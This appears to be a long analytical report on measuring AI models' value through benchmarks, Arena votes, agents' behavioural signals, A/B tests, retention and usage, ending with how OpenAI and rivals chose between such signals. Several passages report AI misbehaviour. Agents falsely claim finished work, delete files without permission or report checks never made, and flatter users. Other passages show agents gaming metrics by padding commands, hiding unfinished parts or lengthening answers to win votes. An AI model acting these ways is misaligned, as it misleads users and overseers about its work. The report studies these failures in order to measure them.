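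| Model | Win rate | Model's time only | One try, then do it yourself | Retry until it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, but once the professional had checked it and redone the failures, the job was only 1.12 times faster. By this formula, a model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. Below that, checking takes more time than the successes save. This may partly explain why the developers METR studied in 2025 were slower with AI.

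Models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals in 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a tie counts as good enough and the times involved are the same as for GPT-5, a rate of 84.9% would make the job about 2.3 times faster. Even a model that never lost would make it only about 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking. To save more time, professionals would have to check less, which increases the risk of missing a catastrophic mistake.

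The estimate doesn't count the time someone would normally spend reviewing a professional's work, and it assumes that a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping. It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which biases it in the opposite direction.

Newer models have scores on a different scale. The July launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a separate test by Artificial Analysis that uses the same tasks but compares models with each other. On 26 November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. With intervals of about ±26 points, the three were effectively tied. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but they don't show how often a model's work matches a professional's.

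Benchmarks of office work can also give conflicting results. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, even though Astra did better on tests involving business software and reasoning about professional documents. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, so it may have stopped before its work was as polished as Sol's. Some users might accept less polished work in return for a faster result.

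### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that clients have already paid for. It comes from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

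Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether it is at least as good by the standards of a paying client. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. When *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. In the latest results, from July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

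The newer models also ran in better harnesses with more resources, so better models don't explain all of this rise. Each had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent reviewed its work as a demanding client would. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. On a typical $200 project, spending the full $150 would save a client only $50, even if the work was good enough.

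The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's standards until the agent gave earlier models about the same success rate as the human judges did, roughly 3%. On newer models the agent accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to help compare versions, but not to tell whether clients would accept the work.

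One project shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice the mismatch, but today's agents are poor at using that kind of software.

GPT-5.5 matched professionals about 85% of the time on GDPval and 6% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, written about earlier models, attributes much of the difference to GDPval's detailed instructions, since freelance clients often leave out details. The type of work probably matters at least as much. Many of the freelance projects require 3D design, video or audio, while GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well. Neither figure measures the share of all work a model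 can do, and a company would learn more from the benchmark whose tasks are more like its own.

### What these measures leave out

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks in both too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. GDPval leaves out work that depends on communication between people, private information, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

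Vague requests are a particular weakness. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote some of the GDPval prompts at 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. FrontierCode tests part of this, because its rubrics give an agent credit for inferring what a maintainer would want. But people often don't know what they want until they see a first draft. A good assistant would ask them or offer alternatives, but GDPval allows only one attempt and no conversation, so a model gets no credit for asking a good question.

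Teaching is even harder to score from a finished piece of work. If a student asks for help with an essay, a chatbot that writes it for them will produce the best essay, but the student may learn more from a chatbot that points out a gap in the argument. To measure that benefit, someone would have to test what the student can do later without the chatbot.

Many conversations produce no work to grade. Someone might talk to a chatbot about whether to leave a job, or want company. There is no professional's version to compare the conversation with, and the person may not know for months whether it helped. Developers can still collect votes on such conversations, but people were most likely to prefer a chatbot that took their side in these cases.

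## Measuring what users do with an agent

People who use an agent leave evidence of how the work is going. They correct it, thank it, download its files or give up, and its commands succeed or fail. These behavioural signals come from tasks that users chose themselves, and nobody has to write an answer key or tests. Unlike votes, they also don't require anyone to compare long pieces of work side by side, which is hard.

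### Voting on two pieces of work

To vote fairly between two agents, a user has to inspect the work of both, and there may be a lot of it. When Arena launched a ranking called Agent Arena in June 2026, it published figures for one week of Agent Mode, the part of its site where visitors give agents whole jobs. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. In one of the longest sessions, a user and an agent reworked the autopilot of an underwater vehicle over 162 turns.

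Two long sessions also diverge. If one agent misreads a file and the other doesn't, the user has to correct them separately and is soon managing two projects. Since October, users have been able to connect Agent Mode to services such as Gmail, where two agents with the same job might both email the same customer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the pairwise vote in *Computer Agent Arena* and tried to make the agents' work easier to inspect. A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop and writes a task, such as posting a CV to a Slack channel. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual computers, and the user watches synchronised recordings of both. The user then picks a winner or declares a tie, and says whether each agent did the task correctly.

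The team collected 3,418 votes, nearly half of them from paid participants. It kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents after removing unsuitable tasks and the weakest agents. When three people judged the same 100 recordings, they agreed fairly well on which agent was better (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

Correctness influenced users' votes most. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first and second, and users judged about 52% of each model's attempts correct, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked last. When both agents were correct, users did not consistently prefer the one that was faster or took fewer steps.

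Users also cared about how an agent worked. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This is only a correlation, and an agent may ask many questions because the task is already going badly. In 100 cases that the team studied closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made progress or tried to fix its mistakes. A benchmark that checks only the final result would give that agent no credit, even though half-finished work can save a user time.

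Users' votes ranked the agents differently from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks with automatic checks. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but below it in the votes. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, solved 60.1% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, while users judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct. The users set different tasks, and their instructions averaged 17 words and were often vague. CoAct-1 also had only 110 votes, so by the rule of thumb given earlier its rating is uncertain by about 65 points either way.

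Wang and colleagues report that some of CoAct-1's tool errors did not show up in the recordings, so voters could see that a task had gone wrong but not why. Recordings are also practical only for fairly short tasks, since few people would watch two versions of a 162-turn session.

### How Agent Arena estimates a model's effect

Agent Arena assigns each session one randomly chosen model, and Arena does not reveal which one, even afterwards. Random assignment spreads difficult jobs and demanding users evenly between models, on average. Arena then looks for signs of success or failure in the session record. It started with five signals, three based on users' reactions and two on how the agent's tools and commands responded.

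| Signal in June 2026 | What Arena recorded | Evidence from | Since 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last press of "approve" or "disapprove" on a task | User | Now called Task Completion |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | User | Still counts |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction | User | Still counts, with a new formula |
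| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from its own error on the command line | Environment | Now Bash Reliability, with a new formula |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Environment | No longer counts |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with an average one. Let T_i be the model used in session i, and Y_i the outcome, for example 1 for an approved task and 0 for a disapproved one. The estimated effect of model t is

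τ̂_t = (Σ_{i: T_i = t} w_i Y_i) / (Σ_{i: T_i = t} w_i) − (Σ_i w_i Y_i) / (Σ_i w_i).

The left-hand fraction is the average outcome with model t, and the right-hand one is the average over all models. The weights are

w_i = q(T_i) / p_i(T_i),

where p_i is the probability that Arena would choose that model for the session, and q is its probability in a fixed baseline, which usually treats all models equally. The weights stop a model that gets more sessions from dominating the average. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

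Suppose model A gets 200 sessions and models B and C get 100 each, and users approve 70%, 60% and 50% of the results. Each of A's sessions has a weight of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and each of the others has a weight of (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3. The three models therefore count equally towards the baseline, which is 60%. The effects are +10 points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. Without the weights, the baseline would be 62.5%, and every model's effect would be 2.5 points lower.

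Arena repeats the calculation for each signal and takes a simple average. If A's effects on the five signals were +10, +6, +4, +2 and −2 points, its overall score would be +4. In the first ranking, Arena reported scores from +10.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort to −25.1% for Grok 4.3.

Equal weights don't give the signals equal influence. If models differed by 30 points on tool hallucination and by only 3 on each of the others, the ranking would mostly reflect tool hallucination. The scores also depend on which models are included. If a model with 80% approval were added to the three above, the baseline would rise to 65% and A's effect would fall from +10 to +5, although A had not changed. A's lead over B would still be 10 points, so a developer tracking a model over time should compare it with another model that has stayed the same.

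### Missing reactions

Random assignment makes sessions comparable when they begin, but users decide later whether to react. Suppose two models each get 1,000 sessions, and the better one satisfies 60% of its users while the worse one satisfies 40%. With the better model, 20% of satisfied users press "approve" and 20% of dissatisfied users press "disapprove", giving 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals, or 60% approval. With the worse model, 20% of satisfied users still press "approve", but most dissatisfied users leave without reacting and only 5% press "disapprove". That gives 80 approvals and 30 disapprovals, or 73% approval. If Arena counts only the tasks that users rated, the worse model scores higher.

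To check for this, Arena could publish how often users of each model react. A high approval rate would be suspect if users rarely reacted.

Automatic switching could cause a similar problem. According to Arena's guide to Agent Mode, the system may move a session to another model when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user, but unless Arena counts the failure against the original model, that model's score will not reflect some of its worst sessions.

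### Repairs to the signals

Two of the original signals had the related flaw of covering only sessions in which something had gone wrong. Steerability, for example, measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user's correction. Suppose that over 1,000 turns, one agent needs 100 corrections and handles 70 well, while another needs 20 and handles 12 well. The first would score 70% and the second 60%, even though the first left 30 problems unresolved and the second left 8.

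On 30 September 2026, Arena began judging every turn it could, so an agent now gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections count more heavily than one that the agent resolves immediately. Arena explained that the newest models needed fewer corrections, an advantage the old score did not reflect.

The bash signal, named after a common command-line program, had the same problem and two more. It measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. Any later command that worked counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated, so an agent could fail to install a program, list the contents of a folder, and appear to have recovered. Arena's rules for detecting errors were also unreliable. They sometimes treated an empty search result as a failure and missed errors inside a chain of commands.

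Since 12 October, a language model has judged the purpose and result of each command and the cause of any error. The score is now based on failures per command, and many models' scores changed as a result. A developer who had trained a model to do well on the June version might have taught it to recover quickly from errors but not to make fewer of them.

On 18 November, Arena replaced the original ranking with the Agent Arena Index, which gives equal weight to four signals and no longer includes tool hallucination. This raises the share of the score based on users' reactions from three-fifths to three-quarters, so the index depends more on what users notice.

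The remaining signals don't always rank models in the same order. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, the model with the best score for task completion came third overall. This is a reason to publish the signals separately, as Arena does, since a user who cares mainly about finished work and a user who dislikes correcting mistakes may prefer different models.

### When the agent wrongly reports success

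An agent can earn approval by saying it has finished when it hasn't. Suppose it falsely tells the owner of the calendar program that it has tested meetings on 29 February. The owner presses "approve" and may not discover the problem until the next leap year. Arena's launch data suggest agents often leave work unfinished. When users asked for several things at once, agents covered everything 58% of the time, left a part incomplete 34% of the time, and dropped a part without saying so 8% of the time.

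On 8 October, Arena introduced a separate ranking called the Alignment Index, which counts three kinds of failure:

- unauthorised actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed
- false attribution, in which it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts
- deceptive completion, in which it claims to have finished a task that it hasn't

The first version covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they hadn't made.

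Measuring these failures is useful because user approval can hide them. The record of a session can show that an agent never ran a test, even if it told the user otherwise. The record may also show that an agent filled in every box of the translator's tax form, but it can't show whether the tax office will accept the claim.

The Alignment Index is separate from the Agent Arena Index, so a model can still rise in the main ranking by misleading users into approving its work. A developer that uses approvals to choose between versions should check whether deceptive completions have risen along with approvals.

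### Experiments on a live product

A company with its own product can track what users do after a session ends. The most reliable way to compare two versions is an A/B test, which randomly gives some users one version and the rest another. Price, brand and existing habits are the same in both groups on average, so they can't explain a difference in the results. Meta ran A/B tests on its chatbots trained on users' heart reactions, and OpenAI ran them before releasing the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

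Agent Arena chooses a model separately for each session, so it can show the effect of using a model for one session but not for a month. In an A/B test, a company can keep each user on one version and compare how many problems each version's users have, how many refunds they ask for and how many still use the product months later.

Such tests need a lot of people. To distinguish a return rate of 51% from one of 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

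n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

users. A popular chatbot can recruit that many in minutes, but a small company selling an agent to accountants may never have enough customers.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the developer still has to decide what to measure and for how long. People may use a new version more because it is new, or dislike it because they have learned to write prompts that suit the old one. Both effects can fade after a few weeks. A developer can keep a small group on the old version for several months to see whether the difference lasts, though those users may be left with a worse product.

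### Retention

Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a week or a month. It can reflect consequences that appear only after a user has voted on a response. A user who sends a customer an email written by a chatbot, and then loses the customer, may stop using the chatbot even if she liked the email when she read it.

However, people may return to a product because their employer chose it or because they have months of saved work in it. Many people use whatever assistant comes with their phone or office software. The translator whose tax claim is wrong could remain a satisfied user for two years before the penalty arrives.

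Dependence is harder to separate from value, because both would raise retention. In the sycophancy experiments, people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side, even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. The developers who refused to work without AI in METR's trial may have done so because it actually saved them time, or because they had become used to working with less effort.

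Good results can also lead people to use an agent less. A student who learns to write essays needs less help with the next essay, and someone whose agent fixes a bug on the first attempt has no reason to send another message about it. For such tasks, a developer should measure whether people come back with new problems, and treat it as a failure when they come back with the same one.

### What people pay for and how much they use

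Payment is stronger evidence of value than a free click, because the customer gives up money. Someone who knowingly renews a $20 subscription presumably expects at least $20 of benefit from it. But the buyer may not be the user, and the price is only a lower bound on the benefit the buyer expects. A company can also gain paying customers by cutting its price or bundling a model with other software, without improving the model.

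A model's share of spending can even move in the opposite direction to its quality. In Arena's coding data from November, the median task cost $13.43 with GPT-6 Astra and $5.53 with GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort, and the newer model had the higher overall score. If customers switched to the newer model and kept doing the same tasks at roughly those prices, OpenAI's revenue from them would fall by 59% even though they were getting better work.

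Differences between companies can be larger still. The median coding task cost $33.11 with Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort and $0.22 with GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort. A ranking by spending would give one typical task on the first model the same weight as 150 on the second. This may be reasonable if customers save the expensive model for their most valuable work, but the totals don't show whether they do.

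Counting tokens instead of dollars removes the effect of price but introduces other biases. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens it sends to each. These counts come from people who can switch models easily, so they may reflect a change in developers' preferences sooner than subscriptions do. But the counts exclude people who use a company's own chatbot or buy directly from it, and they give more weight to software that runs all day than to someone who asks one important question.

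A model can also use more tokens because it is worse. Arena measured the actual cost of sessions and found that some models with low list prices were expensive in practice, because they took more steps per turn or needed more turns before the user was satisfied. Each extra step or turn would raise such a model's share of tokens.

Defaults also affect which models get used, because a program may be choosing the model. In May 2026, Arena's site began using Max, a router that selects a model for each request, as the default for chatting with a single model. Arena built Max using its users' votes, so a model that wins votes may get more traffic from the router. Anyone who treated that traffic as independent evidence of the model's popularity would be counting the same votes twice.

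Usage data are most informative when people can compare the alternatives and switch easily. If customers tried two models on the same kind of work, at known prices, and then moved most of that work to one of them, a developer would learn more from that choice than from either model's total token count.

### Whether the signals would survive optimisation

Users' behaviour can reveal problems that votes and benchmarks miss. A fixed benchmark rarely includes a user who changes her mind halfway through a task, and a vote on the final result doesn't record how many corrections it took. In Arena's launch data, half of users took back some control after the agent's first reply, while 22% handed over more. This suggests that good help often depends on how an agent responds after the user has seen its first attempt.

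But these signals could become less reliable if developers trained models on them. In Meta's experiment, training on hearts led the chatbot to say "bye" more often. An agent rewarded for praise could learn to ask for it or to exaggerate how good its work was, and one rewarded for approvals could learn to hide unfinished parts.

Steerability could encourage sycophancy, because a user who corrects an agent is sometimes wrong, and an agent that explains why may annoy the user and lose credit. Arena found that agents sounded firm in 26% of their replies to corrections, but declined to make the change in only 2.7% and argued that the user was wrong in 1.4%. Training on accepted corrections could make agents give way even more often. To prevent this, a developer could include cases where the user's correction is known to be wrong, and reward the agent for politely saying so.

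Flattery is less likely to improve signals from the environment, but an agent can still exploit them. If an agent makes 5 errors in 50 commands, its failure rate is 10%. It could halve that rate by adding 50 useless commands that always work. It could also avoid errors by not using the command line when the job requires it. The language model that now judges each command might notice some of the useless ones, but a developer would do better to measure errors per completed task as well.

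There is some evidence that training a model on what happens when someone uses its output can help. In November, Arena reported training a model with rewards from AI agents that tried out the applications the model built. The model gained 50 points on Arena's scale. This method tests whether a button works rather than whether the page looks good, so it avoids some of the weaknesses of a quick vote. But the agents stand in for users, and they may miss what makes an application confusing or pointless to a person.

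## How developers choose between the signals

A developer has to choose between votes, benchmarks and behavioural signals only when they favour different models. This happens often, and even Arena's own leaderboards can rank models differently.

### One week in November 2026

IT之家 reports Arena's results for 16–22 November on its leaderboards for text, front-end coding (building web pages) and agents. Each agent score measures how much better sessions went with that model than with an average one.

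| Model | Text | Front-end coding | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 (1st) | 1769 (4th) | +16.9% (3rd) a week earlier |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 (3rd) | 1765 (6th) | +18.3% (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 (5th) | 1819 (2nd) | +19.1% (2nd) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 (7th) | 1824 (1st) | +27.4% (1st) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | outside the top ten | 1766 (5th) | +13.9% (7th) |

Each leaderboard has its own scale, so a rating of 1824 for coding isn't better than 1527 for text. The rating gaps within each leaderboard imply that Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 53% of votes against Claude Fable 5.2 on text but only 42% on front-end coding. OpenAI had none of the top ten models for text but four of the top ten for front-end coding.

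The text and front-end boards both use votes and differ mainly in the kind of work being judged, though some models also ran at different effort settings on the two boards. Their disagreement is therefore not one between human votes and test results. A developer who chooses a signal also chooses which tasks to count.

The same models led all three boards in IT之家's summary for the previous week. This is weak evidence that the order is stable, because Carbon had almost the same number of votes in both weeks, and most of them were probably the same votes.

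### How far the signals agree

Different benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared the rankings from pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

The wide range of models inflates these figures. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, so any two tests will tend to rank them the same way. A developer comparing two versions trained in the same month can expect much less agreement between tests.

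Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to separate what benchmarks share from what is left over. The method first finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounts for about half of the variation and gives positive weight to benchmarks of every kind, so it looks like general capability.

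The second is much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI had to fill in missing benchmark scores from those of similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

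The large shared component has two possible explanations. One underlying ability may improve everything, in which case it hardly matters which good benchmark a developer optimises for. Alternatively, customers may want many separate abilities, and developers may pay to improve each of them. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at maths.

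Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including instruction following, understanding long documents and graduate-level reasoning. Two of their models had Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316, so voters would split almost evenly between them, but their skill profiles were clearly different. The ratings don't show this difference, which could matter a lot to someone who needs a model to read contracts.

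Agreement between user votes and benchmarks varies. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five models by how well they played dialogue games. The order matched that of Arena, which ranks models by user votes, for eight of the ten pairs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra came third of the five in the games and 91st on Arena. *DR-Arena* (2026) found that two fixed benchmarks for research agents correlated negatively with votes on Search Arena. Rankings based on votes can also differ by topic. In Jung and colleagues' data, the ranking for home maintenance questions had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.70 for web front-ends and 0.60 for data processing.

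### Whether raising one score raises the others

All of these studies compare finished models. A developer choosing an optimisation target needs to know how raising one score affects the others, and this can differ considerably from how the scores relate across finished models.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot, working for up to six days without human help. The researchers then scored the ten models on 20 benchmarks and had people vote for the answers they preferred. They measured each model's benchmark progress as the share of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own chatbot version that it had closed, taking the median across 12 benchmarks.

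Across the ten models, benchmark progress and ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was highest for WildBench (0.95), in which a language model judges answers to chat requests. For two maths competitions, it was 0.10 and −0.30. The model with the best score on one of these competitions ranked eighth in voters' ratings, partly because it sometimes reasoned for so long that it reached the length limit before answering.

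In a second stage, each agent received the votes from its own model's contests, which numbered between 213 and 276, and had three more days to improve the model. Huang and colleagues measured each rating relative to NVIDIA's unchanged chatbot, with style control. Eight of the ten ratings rose, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten, while median benchmark progress rose by only 2 points. The changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models.

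| Agent that trained the model | Change in rating | Change in benchmark progress | Median answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 |

Some agents tried to win votes with longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its instructions and training data to encourage it. But length isn't the only factor, since the Step-trained model gained 98 points without writing longer answers.

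The MiniMax-trained model lost benchmark points mostly because of how it formatted its answers. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring software reads, which few users would mind. However, its score for giving useful help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, and its rating with voters still went up.

The experiment can't show that votes caused the gains, because no agent had three extra days without votes. Each model also had roughly 150 to 200 usable votes per stage, so by the rule of thumb given earlier, its rating was uncertain by about 50 points either way. That much uncertainty could hide a real link between the two kinds of gain. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a version voters like more has improved in other ways.

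### Weighting two scores

When two scores disagree, a developer can combine them, but the result depends on the weights. For example, a developer might be choosing between two models with the scores of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. On Text Arena, Argon scores 1520 and Opus 5.5 scores 1506, which gives Argon an expected 52% of the votes between them, a net win rate of 4 points (52 − 48). On FrontierCode 2.0, which bases its scores on maintainers' criteria, Opus 5.5 leads by 19.2 points, with 45.5% to Argon's 26.3%.

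Let w be the weight on coding, and count a point of net win rate as equal to a point on the benchmark. The overall advantage of Opus 5.5 is then

19.2w − 4.0(1 − w),

which is positive when w is above 4.0/23.2, or about 17%. A developer who gave coding less weight than that would choose Argon.

That threshold looks precise, but it depends on choices that have nothing to do with the models.

| Scores compared | Weight on coding at which Opus 5.5 wins |
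|---|---|
| Net win rate and FrontierCode 2.0 | 17% |
| Win rate above 50% and FrontierCode 2.0 | 9% |
| Net win rate and FrontierCode 1.1 | 36% |

Measuring Argon's lead as 2 points above an even split, instead of 4 points over its opponent, nearly halves the threshold. Using the older version of the benchmark, where the gap was 7.1 points, more than doubles the threshold. Given the uncertainty in the Arena ratings alone, the 17% figure could be anywhere between about 8% and 25%. The scores also may not be for quite the same product, because Opus 5.5 ran at its "high" setting on Text Arena, while Cognition reports each model at its best effort setting.

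The two scales share no unit, because one measures how often people prefer an answer and the other measures how well a code change meets a list of criteria. To compare them, the developer has to judge what each is worth to its users. If users start 100 chats for every coding task, and each FrontierCode point counts as one more successful task in a hundred, Opus 5.5 is the better choice when a successful coding task is worth at least 21 times as much as getting the preferred answer in a chat. A successful coding task might be worth less than that to a company whose users mostly want help with emails, and could easily be worth more to a software company.

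Developers can at least make the judgement openly. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight the kinds of Arena prompts that matter to them and see how the ranking changes. They tried it with ten practitioners, which shows that people can use such a tool but not that it helps them choose better models.

### What OpenAI did

In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Jonathan Low republished, he told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. His memo's first priority was "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. As an example, he said OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena", a public ranking.

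OpenAI's public explanation was less specific. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said the alert would help the company focus and improve its models faster in the areas it cared about most (Fortune, 2025). Journalists inferred commercial reasons. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI on Arena, and the Journal pointed out that OpenAI needed to keep growing to pay for its computing contracts. In The Information's *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, several employees said that making the model more intelligent no longer seemed to matter to most of the chatbot's users.

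People inside OpenAI disagreed about what to prioritise. The Journal reported that Fidji Simo, who led its products, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers put more emphasis on reasoning models, which were better at hard problems but often too slow for everyday tasks such as drafting an email. A spokeswoman denied that the two approaches were in conflict.

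The dispute continued into 2026, when ten current and former employees said in a Financial Times report that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, The Irish Times, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power. Both accounts could be true if Chen counted long-term work on language models as foundational research.

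OpenAI also kept working on coding, launching GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model scored markedly higher on coding benchmarks, according to *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026). By spring the company was turning towards coding and business customers. It wound down Sora and moved resources to its coding agent, Codex, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. It also combined Codex with ChatGPT. The two products had previously competed for computing power and engineers, according to The Next Web.

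OpenAI's executives gave several reasons for the change. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, wrote in a memo quoted by The Decoder that the market had moved from prompts to agents. In Kantrowitz's interview about the new strategy, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said he was confident that text models would lead to artificial general intelligence. Altman later told Time that the company had made "missteps" in product direction and pretraining.

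Outside observers emphasised competition and money. eWeek pointed to the success of Anthropic's coding agent and to Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. The Next Web thought a single platform would also be easier to explain to investors. None of these explanations, from inside or outside, was that votes had proved a poor measure of user value.

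By November, less than a year after the memo, OpenAI had no model in the top ten on Text Arena. This could reflect a shift of effort to coding, but its rivals may simply have improved faster.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta did

In December 2025, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is in 'code red' as rivals Claude and Gemini catch up* described OpenAI and Google as competing for the general public and Anthropic as concentrating on businesses and complicated coding. Epoch AI inferred from the pattern of benchmark scores that Anthropic was deliberately building its models with this focus. These are outsiders' interpretations, but they fit how Anthropic advertises its models.

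Anthropic's results show that a developer can emphasise coding and still do well with voters. No Claude model was in the overall top 20 in Jung and colleagues' mid-2025 data, but in November 2026 Claude models held six of the top ten places on Text Arena. Coding work may have improved the models more generally, or Anthropic may also have worked on what voters like. The rankings can't show which.

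Google and Meta both tested private models on Arena, and Meta also used its rating there to publicise Llama 4. Epoch AI noted that when Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table in which the model had the best results on 19 benchmarks. Each company could advertise both kinds of score. It is harder to tell how much weight each gave to votes when choosing between versions, because the private tests show only what the companies measured.

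### Why a developer might favour one signal

A developer's choice of signal depends first on its customers. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs answers that people enjoy reading, even if most of them pay nothing. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that this audience was a more lasting advantage for OpenAI than having the best model. A business that pays for an agent is more likely to care whether the agent finishes its work, so a task benchmark measures something closer to what the business is buying.

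Developers also need scores quickly. Tests can run overnight, whereas Huang and colleagues needed four days to collect 1,685 votes at a conference and online, and nearly a quarter of those votes failed their checks. Arena's AutoEval is faster, but it only predicts votes.

This difference matters even more in training, when a model may make millions of attempts and each needs a score. A test can provide the reward directly. To use votes, developers usually need a reward model that predicts them, and that model can be less reliable than it looks. One agent in *RSI Arena* used a reward model to choose prompts and checkpoints, and found that the reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone did. Tests also have a weakness, because models can learn to game them.

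A company can get publicity from any ranking it leads, because journalists and customers can understand "first on Arena" without knowing how the ranking works. A developer that wants publicity therefore has reason to work hard to close the 24-point gap between seventh place and first, even though fixing a rare but serious mistake might do more for users.

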